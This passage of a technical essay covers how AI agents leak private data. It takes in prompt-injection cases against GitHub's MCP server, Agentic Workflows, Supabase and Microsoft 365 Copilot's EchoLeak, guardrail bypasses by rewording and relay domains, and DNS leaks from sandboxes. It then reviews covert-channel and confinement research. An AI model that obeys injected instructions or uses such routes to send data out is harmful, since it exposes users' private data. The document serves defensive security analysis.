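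The set of permitted readers can also change. *Multilevel Security* describes a stores-management system for the Royal Air Force, a ten-year, $500 million project covering 80 bases. Its builders initially made two databases, one for "Restricted" items such as jet fuel and one for "Secret" items such as nuclear bombs, with a device between them to enforce the separation. The government then relaxed its classification rules at the end of the Cold War, and that change alone meant the original design no longer fit the policy. Almost all the information that remained secret turned out to be static, such as operating manuals, and the air force moved it to a CD in a safe.

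Goguen and Meseguer argue that different organisations need different security policies, so securing a system should begin with finding out what a particular community needs. Of the four stages they propose, only the last, checking a model of the system against the stated requirement, is purely mathematical.

### Fixing the environment

Administrators can instead make the label true by controlling the environment. If they lock the folder's sharing settings, restrict the network and keep outsiders off the system, then R(a, E) stays within A(d) in every environment that can still arise. This is more promising than either kind of labelling, but the protection comes entirely from these controls, and the label adds none.

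Gligor's guide gives an example from operating systems in which two programs share an area of memory, and each can request and release pieces of it while running. This lets them pass information that the policy forbids. If the designers stop programs from requesting memory in the shared area while running, the channel disappears, even though the security policy is unchanged. Lampson's 1973 *A Note on the Confinement Problem* likewise defines confinement as the problem of constraining a service, so the constraint has to come from the program's environment.

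Fixing the environment works only if the administrators have identified every way for information to move. Ryan makes this point in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* about the Bell–LaPadula model, an influential set of rules for military computers. The rules forbid a program from reading anything above its security level or writing anything below it. This stops secrets from flowing to lower levels, provided that reading and writing are the only ways to access data and that each moves information only in the expected direction. Fetching a web page breaks the second condition, because the request also carries information out.

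Administrators may also be unable to control some of the environment. For example, a company that banned public repositories across its GitHub organisation would probably not have stopped most of the screenshot leaks that Glow found, because they went through employees' own accounts.

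## Shared storage and logs as ways out

Agents constantly save files, comment on tickets, update records and print progress messages. A tool's author can reasonably describe each of these actions as work on the user's own data, but the data gets out when someone else opens the file, ticket, record or log, perhaps months later.

The table covers six common places. A build log is the record software produces while it compiles and tests a program. Telemetry is usage data that a program sends to its maker or an analytics company.

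| Place | What the action looks like on paper | Who can read the result | What makes it external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synced folder | Saving a file | Everyone with access to the folder, on all their devices | An outsider's access, often through a folder higher up |
| Code repository | Proposing a change or adding a file | Anyone with read access | Public visibility |
| Ticket | Adding a comment | Anyone who can open the ticket, often including the person who filed it | A public tracker, or a customer's access |
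| Database row | Updating a record | Anyone to whom an application shows the row | The application's design and access rules |
| Build log | Printing a line of text | Usually anyone who can read the repository | The repository's visibility |
| Telemetry | Nothing, because the tool reports in the background | The tool's maker and its suppliers | Reporting that is switched on |

### Repositories and tickets

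Anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public GitHub repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a disclosure by the security company Invariant Labs, describes a user who has one public and one private repository and connects an agent to both through GitHub's MCP server. A stranger files an issue containing a prompt injection on the public repository. When the user asks the agent to look through the open issues, the agent reads the private repository and puts what it finds in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. Invariant Labs demonstrated this on a test account using Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The pull request contained the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

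The agent wrote to a repository that its own user controlled, and the call gave the repository's name but not whether it was public or private. The application in the test asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The disclosure does not attribute the problem to the server's code, and says that GitHub could not solve it alone with a patch. It recommends, among other things, limiting each session to a single repository. Nobody then needs to work out who the readers are, because whatever the agent reads in a repository can only go back to people who can already read it. The limit also rules out any task that spans two repositories. The example rule covers only repository actions, so it would not stop an agent from copying a salary from the user's mailbox into a public pull request. Invariant Labs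 sells software that enforces such rules.

That August, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan takes visibility into account, but it would probably have let Invariant's pull request through because a salary is not a credential.

A similar leak later affected GitHub's own agent product, Agentic Workflows, which runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had already warned in March that a prompt-injected agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments, and had described isolating the agent in a container behind a firewall. When the product entered public preview in June, GitHub (2026) listed read-only permissions by default and a validation step for the agent's outputs.

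In July, Levi's *GitLost* described how researchers at Noma Security got private material out of such a workflow. The workflow could read a new issue, reply with a comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a comment on the public issue. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by rewording the request. A firewall around the agent does little here, because the data moves from one part of GitHub to another, where the public can read it.

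That comment was external because the issue was in a public repository and the workflow had access to private ones. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a workflow cannot read other repositories unless its owner supplies an access token for them. The default setup was therefore not exposed to this leak; the danger came from an extra permission, as it did with Hardy's compiler.

Noma proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *GitLost*, a news report from the same week, says that GitHub had not added one. Agentic Workflows became generally available in November with read-only defaults and separate jobs for writing. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), those protections do not cover workflows with direct write permission or custom jobs, so whether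 they apply depends on how each team configures its workflow.

Some of the screenshot leaks Glow found, which involved no attacker, would have been easier to catch. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent created a new public repository in a developer's personal account and posted images of a utility company's billing records there. The agent set the visibility itself, so a rule that checked the call's inputs could have stopped it. Such a rule could miss other cases. In about a third of the affected organisations, Glow found developers running a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review, and a request to run such a tool may not include a visibility setting. These leaks are also hard to find afterwards, because many scanners read text but not images.

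### Database rows

Supabase provides databases for people who build apps. In mid-2025 a security firm, General Analysis, published an attack on a developer who connects a coding assistant to such a database and asks it to list the latest support tickets. Willison (2025) explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the assistant has an administrative role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user may read. Customers write the tickets, so an attacker can put an injected instruction in one. The assistant then copies private data from elsewhere in the database into a text field that the attacker can see.

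In the database, this is a routine update to one of the company's own records. A developer who followed the annotation examples in Nuxt's guide would mark the tool closed-world. Row-level security could fail to help even if it worked perfectly for the attacker's own account, because the attacker only opens a ticket they are entitled to read. The support application makes the write external by showing that field to the customer.

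Supabase's response, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), says that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, and had experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers never to connect agents to production data (the live records of real users) and to use development databases or anonymised copies instead. This removes the private data but still lets the agent write. Supabase concedes that many people who build apps with AI have no separate development database.

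The Supabase server also offers a read-only mode, which Supabase's current documentation recommends by default. In this mode, the server disables every tool that changes anything and runs queries as a database user that cannot write. The software enforces the read-only label, so the agent can't put private data in the ticket through this server. But Supabase still calls prompt injection the "number one concern" in read-only mode, because the agent may expose what it reads in another way. For example, a second server in the same session might let it post comments.

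### Build logs and telemetry

The clearest case of a leak through logs was a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other systems depend on. It involved no AI agent. The attacker targeted tj-actions/changed-files, a popular add-on for GitHub's build system that works out which files a change affects. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*, versions 1 to 45.0.7 pointed to the attacker's malicious code on 14 and 15 March 2025, and this allowed outsiders to discover secrets by reading the build logs. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, GitHub tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk. The maintainers fixed the add-on in version 46.0.1.

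The malicious code had the same effect inside every build, but the exposure depended on who could read the logs. SC Media's *GitHub Action bug allows supply chain attack, added to CISA list* reports that anyone with read access to a repository could see its logs. For a public repository that meant everyone, and Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* reports that within a day the security company StepSecurity had found secrets in the logs of several public repositories. Even in a private repository, too many people may have been able to read the logs, because a contractor who is allowed to read the code is not necessarily allowed to have the keys to the company's servers.

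Agents can put private data in logs without any attack, since a harness may record each tool call with its inputs and results. Supabase recommends logging all queries that go through its MCP server, and Invariant Labs recommends continuous monitoring with an audit trail. This is sensible advice, but it puts a copy of any private data the agent handled in the log, where the people who run the monitoring can read it. Attackers can also look for secrets in logs. GitHub's account of its security design includes a prompt-injected agent that searches workflow logs for credentials.

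Telemetry is harder to label, because the agent doesn't ask for it. Shi and colleagues found a weather tool that reported each query to an analytics service, although the agent had only requested a forecast. Similarly, phone app developers commonly include other companies' code for crash reports, analytics and advertising. On Android, this code gets all the access the user has granted the app.

### How Android apps got around their permissions

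An Android app needs permission to read certain data, such as the phone's location or its IMEI, a number unique to each handset. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) tested whether apps without permission obtained the data anyway. They downloaded 252,864 versions of 88,113 popular apps from the US Google Play Store and ran each version for ten minutes on one of about a dozen real phones, using software to supply random taps and swipes. A modified operating system recorded which files the app opened, and a monitor inspected its network traffic, decrypting it where possible.

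The researchers looked for apps that transmitted protected data without the matching permission. They sorted these cases by type of data and destination. They took one example from each group and worked out by hand how the app had obtained the data, then searched the whole collection of apps for the same code.

| Data | How apps got it without permission | Apps caught sending it | Apps containing the code |
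|---|---|---|---|
| IMEI | From a file that another app had saved in shared storage | 13 | 159 |
| Phone's network hardware address | Through a system call with no permission check | 42 | 12,408 |
| Wi-Fi router's hardware address, which can reveal location | From the phone's network records or the router itself | 5 | 355 |
| GPS location | From location details embedded in the user's photos | 1 | 1 |

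The last column greatly overstates the number of apps that got around a missing permission, because most apps with the code could read the data legitimately. Of the 12,408 apps that could obtain the phone's hardware address, only 748 lacked the permission. (For the router, the study's introduction gives 5 apps with the code, not 355.)

The IMEI case most closely resembles an agent saving a file. Two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, supplied code that many developers built into their apps. If one of those apps had permission to read the IMEI, the code saved the number in storage that other apps could read. The same company's code in an app without that permission then read it from there. Reardon and colleagues replaced the saved data with their own values and saw the apps send these to the companies' servers, which confirmed that the shared file was the source.

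Baidu's code was in 153 apps, 20 of which lacked permission to read the IMEI. Those 20 together had at least 700 million installations. Each step looked acceptable alone, because one app read a number it was allowed to read and saved a file, and another app opened a file in shared storage. Android's permission protected the official way of reading the IMEI but not copies of the number. Other companies' apps could also read Baidu's file if their developers knew how.

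The count of 13 apps is a minimum, because random taps rarely get past a login screen, some apps do not communicate through a monitor, and the study looked only for identifiers and location, not for contacts or messages. The researchers were careful not to count every suspicious transmission. They saw 70 apps send location data without permission, but attributed most cases to advertising companies that had estimated the location from the phone's internet address.

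Google paid the researchers a bounty and used Android 10 to address many of the problems, but this did not help people whose phones could not run it. *Android 10 for Developers*, from Android Developers, says that apps can no longer read the IMEI or similar permanent identifiers, and that they can keep their own files in private storage. The Android Developers page on data identifiers adds that apps lost access to system files describing the phone's network state, which had revealed the router's address.

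The new storage rules changed who could read a saved file, but they were difficult to introduce, and much of the work fell to app developers. Android Police's *Android 11 will step up privacy with temporary permissions and scoped storage* (2020) reports that Google had planned to require them for every app updated for Android 10, but developers protested because they would have to rewrite their apps. One developer's test program also showed file access running about 11 times slower on one phone. According to Android Developers' *Privacy in Android 11*, Google made the rules compulsory for apps that target Android 11 or higher.

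### Who can read this place now, and who could later?

A harness could label a write correctly if it had up-to-date answers to both parts of this question for every copy of the data, for as long as each copy exists. Checking who can currently read the data is sometimes easy. For example, GitHub can check whether a repository is public, and the secret scan on its MCP server already relies on this.

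Inherited sharing makes the check harder. A folder often inherits its readers from the folder above it, and a group with access may contain other groups. The harness has to trace all of these to list who has access, and the agent's account may not have permission to view each group's members. In a case like Supabase's, the harness would also need a list of the fields that the support application shows to customers.

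People can later change who has access to stored data. Unless an administrator locks the sharing settings, the harness would have to repeat the check after every change and remove any data that the new readers aren't allowed to see.

Deleting the data may leave copies behind. A colleague who loses access to a synced folder may still have its files on a laptop. A backup has its own administrators, can outlast the original, and may be restored to a folder that different people can read. Data can also leak when the settings are correct. GitHub's *Incident Report* (2016) describes how a fault on the site sent some requests to the wrong repositories and disclosed private data.

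Log processors are perhaps the hardest case. Many companies send their logs to an outside firm for storage and search, and some of that firm's staff and suppliers may be able to read them. The company may have agreed to this for technical messages without expecting an agent to quote a salary file in an error report. The company's access settings don't list these outside readers, so the harness would have to get the list from the firm, which may not know who has access at its suppliers.

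## Images, links and name lookups fetched automatically

Private data in a shared folder or ticket usually goes no further until somebody opens it. It can leave much faster when an agent's output causes other software to contact an outside server. This can happen even when the agent only answers its user or runs a command its developers considered harmless.

### Why showing an answer can send data

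A chat message that shows a picture often contains only the picture's address. The program that displays the message requests the picture from the server at that address, and the server's operator can see the whole address.

Web addresses routinely carry information. OpenAI's help pages give the example of a car-search link that includes the fact that the user lives in London, which the user may well want to share with the search service. But OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses people request. If a prompt injection leads a model to put private data into an address on an attacker's server, the attacker can read the data in the server's log once any program requests that address. The user may notice nothing, because programs load images in the background.

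When somebody posts a link in Slack or Discord, the app fetches the page to show a preview with its title and a picture. Willison (2024) points out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that this can also leak data if a chatbot with access to private information posts the link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* adds that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the user to click.

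Suppose an agent's answer includes an address on a stranger's server, and part of a private document is in that address. What happens next depends on the program that shows the answer:

| Program showing the answer | What it does with the address | Does the stranger's server receive the data? |
|---|---|---|
| A window that shows plain text | Displays the characters | Only if the user opens the address |
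| A chat window that loads remote images | Requests the image | Yes, immediately |
| A messaging app with link previews | Fetches the page to build a preview | Yes, immediately |
| The same app with previews turned off | Displays a link | Only if the user clicks |

The agent writes the same text every time. In the earlier notation, R(a, E) includes the stranger in the second and third rows. "Answer the user" is therefore external communication in a client that loads remote images, but not in one that shows plain text. (In the last two rows the messaging company also carries the message, so the answer may be external anyway if the company can read it and isn't allowed to.)

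A permission label on a tool can't prevent this kind of leak, because a final answer is not a tool call. Reading the answer may not reveal the leak either. In an experiment on automatic link previews, *Silent Egress* (2026) found that the assistant's visible reply usually looked harmless.

Messaging app developers and agent developers share responsibility for preventing data leaks through link previews. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people use through messaging apps, was exposed to these leaks in its default Telegram configuration. Turning previews off fixed the problem. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to let previews be turned off for individual chats or channels, and agent developers to use that setting.

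### EchoLeak

In the best-known case, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger's email could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, to disclose internal data without the user clicking on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that got past three safeguards in Copilot: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a content security policy. A content security policy lists the places from which a browser may load images and other material.

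The content security policy allowed the browser to contact a Microsoft Teams service, which relayed the request to an outside server. The policy controlled the browser's first contact but not what the service did next, so a request that looked internal had an external effect.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 (critical) on CVSS, a common scale for rating vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both described it as a flaw that an attacker could exploit over the network without an account or any action by the user.

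Aim reported the problem privately in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and customers did not need to do anything. The vendor of a hosted service can fix a flaw for every customer at once.

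In July, Microsoft (2025) listed "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, meaning that fixed rules block these methods whatever an attacker gets the model to write. Cyber Security News reports that the blocked methods include injected images and malicious links.

Such rules protect only against the methods their writers know about. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes two later vulnerabilities. SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) also relied on rendering, while Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307) used a different route for outgoing requests in Copilot.

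### Approved sources and harmless recipients

Other products have had similar trouble with lists of approved sources. Willison keeps a running record of published attacks, including these three:

| Product | Weakness | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | The list of approved image sources included a domain whose registration had expired | Corrected the list and added a control on the links its agent can generate |
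| Google Antigravity, a coding tool, November 2025 | It displayed remote images; separately, its browser's default list of approved sites included one where anyone can record incoming requests | Called the image behaviour "intended"; listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue that it was working to fix |
| Superhuman, an email assistant, January 2026 | An approved Google domain also hosted forms that store whatever they receive | Treated the report as a high priority and issued a fix |

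Salesforce's list may well have been correct originally, but it became unsafe when a domain on it expired and anyone could register that domain, as the researchers did. Superhuman's list was unsafe because outsiders could collect data through the approved domain, even though Google owned it. An approved domain is safe only if no outsider can read the data sent to it, and a well-known owner does not guarantee that.

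Google's first answer on Antigravity is harder to defend. The fact that a coding tool is meant to display images doesn't settle whether it should contact any server named in an injected instruction. Google's later "known issues" entry was about the browser agent, so it did not change the earlier answer about images.

Willison also records a May 2026 case in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, whose agents could email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could contain remote images, so opening an email could send data to an outside server even though the user was the only recipient.

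The case shows a limit of labels that take a call's inputs into account. The recipient's address is enough to mark an email to a stranger as external, but whether an email to the user is external depends on how the mail program displays it.

### A list of safe commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to confirm many commands but runs those on a list it treats as safe without asking. Before version 1.0.4, it could read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-55284, attributes this vulnerability to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

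To exploit this reliably, an attacker would need to get untrusted content into the agent's context. That would complete Willison's lethal trifecta, because the prompt that should have stopped external communication did not appear.

The record gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also gives a score of 7.5 under version 3, the version used for EchoLeak's scores. CISA's assessment, added to the record in August 2025, lists no exploitation.

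Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4, which users with automatic updates received. It later forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update. Given the stated cause, the fix was to narrow the list, so more commands need approval.

This is the clearest failure of a per-command label among the published cases. The harness checked the command against the list and ran it, as its developers intended. Nobody had to bypass the confirmation system, because the command was wrongly labelled "safe".

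Part of the failure was an ordinary mistake: most developers' computers are online, so a more careful author could have kept commands that send data over the network off the list. The rest is harder to avoid, because whether a command contacts another machine depends on the environment it runs in. The original list could not have caused this leak on a computer with no network connection, while even a command that only reads a file contacts another machine if the file is on a network drive. A narrower list relies on fewer bad assumptions about the environment, but it still relies on some assumptions.

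### Name lookups from closed sandboxes

Developers often run an agent's code in a sandbox that blocks connections to the internet. A program in the sandbox may still be able to look up a domain name, and the lookup itself can cross the trust boundary.

Computers find each other by numerical addresses, while people and programs mostly use names. The domain name system (DNS) translates one into the other:

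1. The program asks a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the network or cloud operator, for the address that goes with a name.
2. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it asks other servers on the internet.
3. The question eventually reaches the server that holds the records for that domain. The domain's owner chooses this server and can log the names people ask about.

A rule against direct connections does not stop a name lookup, because the program never connects to the domain owner's server itself. A resolver outside the sandbox forwards the lookup to that server. The name being looked up can contain information, which then reaches whoever runs the server.

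OpenAI had blocked ordinary outgoing requests from the environment where ChatGPT runs code and analyses files, but name lookups still worked. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that a single malicious prompt could cause a user's messages and uploaded files to leak through these lookups. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the issue on 20 February, over a month before Check Point published, and that there was no evidence of malicious use. According to *ChatGPT flaw let hackers steal data via DNS queries* (Salmon, 2026), OpenAI said it had already identified the underlying problem itself.

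ChatGPT normally asks users for approval before sending their information to a third party, but it did not do so here. According to Check Point, the model assumed the environment could not send data out directly, so it "did not recognize that behavior as an external data transfer". The approval step relied on an incorrect description of the environment.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) took longer to settle on a response to a similar finding. Its AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code for customers' agents and offers a "Sandbox" mode, which AWS originally described as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that the sandbox could still look up public names and gives this timeline:

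| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the problem |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November | AWS says it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and is working on a sturdier one |
| 23 December | AWS decides against a fix and says it will change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April | AWS closes the route |

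AWS scored the issue at 7.5, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that in March AWS regarded the behaviour as intended. Sandbox mode lets code use Amazon's storage service, S3, and AWS said publicly that it enabled name resolution so that S3 operations would work. AWS first changed the label to fit what the environment allowed, and changed the environment itself after the findings became public.

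The original label, "sandbox", may have made the risk worse. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, reported the same weakness to AWS in November 2025. It says customers who trust the label often give this code access to sensitive resources that they would never give to code with an open internet connection. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read all the S3 storage in a customer's account.

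AWS now describes Sandbox mode more cautiously in *Resource management*, as giving "limited external network access to AWS services". The automated check described in AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* looks for a private network mode and fails any interpreter set to Sandbox or Public.

### Comparing the remedies

**Not loading remote content** is the simplest remedy. A client that shows an image's address as text makes no request, and software that posts to Slack can turn off link previews for its messages. Users lose images and previews, and clicking a link can still leak data. Remote loading also has to be turned off in every program that might display the agent's output, including the mail program in the Copilot Cowork case.

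It does nothing about pages that the agent fetches itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which a malicious email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send inbox data to an outside site. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and employer might have no record of it. Researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

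**Restricting image sources** to an approved list lets a client still show some images. Microsoft did this in Bing Chat in May 2023, while OpenAI showed little interest in a fix, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written by a researcher who reported the image problem to both companies that year. The restriction blocks the obvious route to an attacker's own server. However, it was in place in the EchoLeak, Agentforce and Superhuman cases, and each time data leaked through a source on the approved list.

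**Fetching only addresses that are already public** is OpenAI's more recent approach. OpenAI checks the exact address against an index built by a web crawler with no access to users' conversations. An address the crawler has already seen is much less likely to contain one user's secrets, so the agent may load it automatically. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI considers lists of trusted sites insufficient because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and because strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

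This check suits agents better than a list of sites because it covers the data in the address as well as the destination. It is less convenient for new or obscure pages, and OpenAI asks for confirmation on every link to sites that opt out of cataloguing. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself, so the page may still be misleading or contain a prompt injection.

Anthropic uses a related rule for Claude's web-fetching tool. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that the tool was meant to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned. This stops the model from building an address that contains private data.

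But the tool would also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could learn about the user from the links Claude chose. The site's owner had written every address in advance, so no address needed to contain anything private. Paul's test recovered the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, which makes it less useful for browsing.

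**Controlling name resolution** addresses a route that the other three remedies leave open, because a lookup can leave a sandbox without any image, link or web page. Operators can turn lookups off or let the resolver answer only for approved names. AWS recommends its VPC mode, which runs the code in a private network the customer controls, together with a DNS firewall that filters lookups. The customer has to set up both. Turning lookups off is safer but breaks any task that needs to find a service by name, as AWS's sandbox needed to do to reach S3.

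## Covert channels and the confinement problem

A name lookup can carry private data out of a sandbox, although its only purpose is to find an address. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a path that carries information against policy through something not meant for communication. An operator who wants the label "cannot communicate externally" to be true has to deal with covert channels after closing the obvious routes. Research on them goes back to 1973 and shows fairly clearly what operators can rule out and what they must give up to do so.

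### Customer, service and owner

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson imagines a program, the customer, that calls another program, the service, and gives it confidential data to work on. The service's owner may want that data. If the service leaks it to the owner, there is generally no sign of the leak, whereas a service that does its job badly at least leaves the customer with wrong results as evidence.

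Confining the service means running it so that it can pass information only to its caller. Confinement does not guarantee that the service will still work, since the system may stop a confined program that tries to leak. An agent that has read a prompt injection is in much the same position, because the user gives it private data and it may be working for an attacker.

Lampson sorts the ways out into three kinds:

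- Storage channels are places that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. One example is a file in the owner's directory. The shared folders, tickets and logs through which agents leak data also belong here.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to send to outsiders, such as its bill.
- Covert channels are not meant for communication at all. The service's effect on the computer's load is one, because another program can notice the machine speeding up or slowing down.

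The bill is the hardest of these to remove. The owner has to receive a copy, and if the service sets the amount, it can choose one that reveals something about the customer's data. Lampson estimates that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. An agent that proposes a meeting time to another firm can leak data in a similar way, since the other firm has to see the time and the agent can choose among several.

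Lampson takes for granted that a confined program keeps nothing from one call to the next, which already excludes an agent that takes notes between sessions. Four rules follow:

1. **Total isolation.** A confined program calls no other program. This is enough to prevent leaks, but it is impractical because even a routine request to the operating system counts as a call.
2. **Transitivity.** If a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.
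3. **Masking.** The caller determines everything that the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels.
4. **Enforcement.** The operating system makes the program's effect on covert channels match what the caller specified, for example by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity.

Masking solves the problem of the bill because the customer works out the amount from the owner's published prices. The service can refuse the job if the amount is wrong. Masking is much harder to apply to an agent that writes emails, because users want the agent to choose the words. If a reply only accepts or declines an invitation, the user could mask it by making that choice personally and having the agent send a fixed text.

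The operating system deserves the customer's trust only if its designers list and block every channel. Lampson thought the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all of them in even a moderately complex system. The note's examples were only those Lampson had been able to think of. If a customer is willing to accept some leakage, an easier option is to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

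### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Defense Department quantified acceptable leakage in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* uses "covert" more broadly than Lampson did, for any channel that a program can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. It distinguishes two types. In a storage channel, one program writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the system's resources, and another gets information from the resulting change in response time.

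| Maximum rate | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High; a system handling classified or sensitive data at several levels should not have such channels | Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this rate |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most applications | Such channels are often deep in the design and expensive to slow down |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit use of the channel, wherever possible | Administrators can detect significant leaks and respond |

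The guideline states that slowing a covert channel often slows the system for legitimate users too. Its limits on channel speed therefore reflect the speed of old terminals and the slowdown that fixes cause, not the value of the data.

### Where the notion applies

A channel is covert only relative to a policy that it breaks. Gligor's 1993 guide, which explained these requirements to developers, limits the definition to nondiscretionary policies, which the system imposes on every program regardless of what the user wants. An example is a rule that nothing may pass from secret files to public ones.

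Under a discretionary policy, users decide who may see their files, and a program that runs for a user can make the same decisions. The operating system cannot determine whether the user wanted the program to share a file. A malicious program can therefore release data with an ordinary request, so Gligor considers it meaningless to ask whether the program could also release data covertly. Discretionary policies still protect each user's files from other users when the software is benign.

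An agent that can email anyone and save to any folder works under a discretionary policy in this sense. Its operator would gain nothing by worrying about leaks through the timing of its requests. The agents that posted screenshots in public repositories, and the workflow that copied a private file into a public comment, used ordinary features of GitHub. Covert channels matter once an operator enforces a rule against sending data out. Name lookups mattered in ChatGPT's code environment because OpenAI had already blocked ordinary outgoing requests.

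### Searching for channels

Under the Orange Book, developers who wanted one of the higher security ratings had to search their systems for covert channels. Gligor describes four main methods:

| Method | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic flow analysis | A tool works out which variables can affect which others from the form of each statement, then tries to prove that every flow is allowed | Many false alarms |
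| Flow analysis with semantics | The analyst also takes into account what the code does and which security checks it has already made | Needs skilled people or a tool built for the particular system |
| Shared resource matrix | The analyst makes a table of operations and shared resources, marks which operations read or change each resource, and looks for resources that one program can change and another can read | Only as good as the description of the system |
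| Noninterference analysis | The analyst tries to prove that one user's actions never affect what another sees | Needs a formal specification or source code, and was impractical by hand for large systems |

Flow analysis tools raised many false alarms. One tool, applied to Honeywell's secure system SCOMP, could not prove 68 flow conditions, but only 14 of those flows caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and 116 of them were false.

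Missed channels are the more serious problem. Gligor compared a matrix based on the reference manuals for Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code for a secure version. The matrix omitted about half of the relevant operations for one of the three variables examined, and a third for another. Formal specifications were also incomplete. Much of SCOMP's code, including code for auditing, debugging and performance monitoring, had no counterpart in its specification. Its developers considered this code irrelevant to security, but it could still contain variables that provided storage channels.

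Even a complete analysis of the software would not find every covert channel. Gligor notes that some will exist however designers specify the operating system, as long as programs share processors, memory and other hardware.

All four methods start from a description of the system. The operator of an office agent has only a partial description, because the agent calls services that other companies run, and for those the operator usually has at most the manual. EchoLeak, for example, used a relay in Microsoft Teams, which an analyst could not have found by reading Copilot's own code.

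### Measuring a channel

If operators cannot remove every channel, they can try to limit how much each one carries. The standard measure is capacity, which comes from information theory. Let X be what the sender does and Y what the receiver observes. The entropy of X measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has an entropy of 0. Write H(X | Y) for the uncertainty about X that remains once the receiver has seen Y. The difference is the mutual information, the amount that gets through:

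I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Capacity is the largest value of I(X; Y) over all probability distributions the sender could use for its actions. The definition uses the maximum because a malicious program will use whatever pattern sends the most information. To get a rate per second, one divides the mutual information by the average time per use before taking the maximum.

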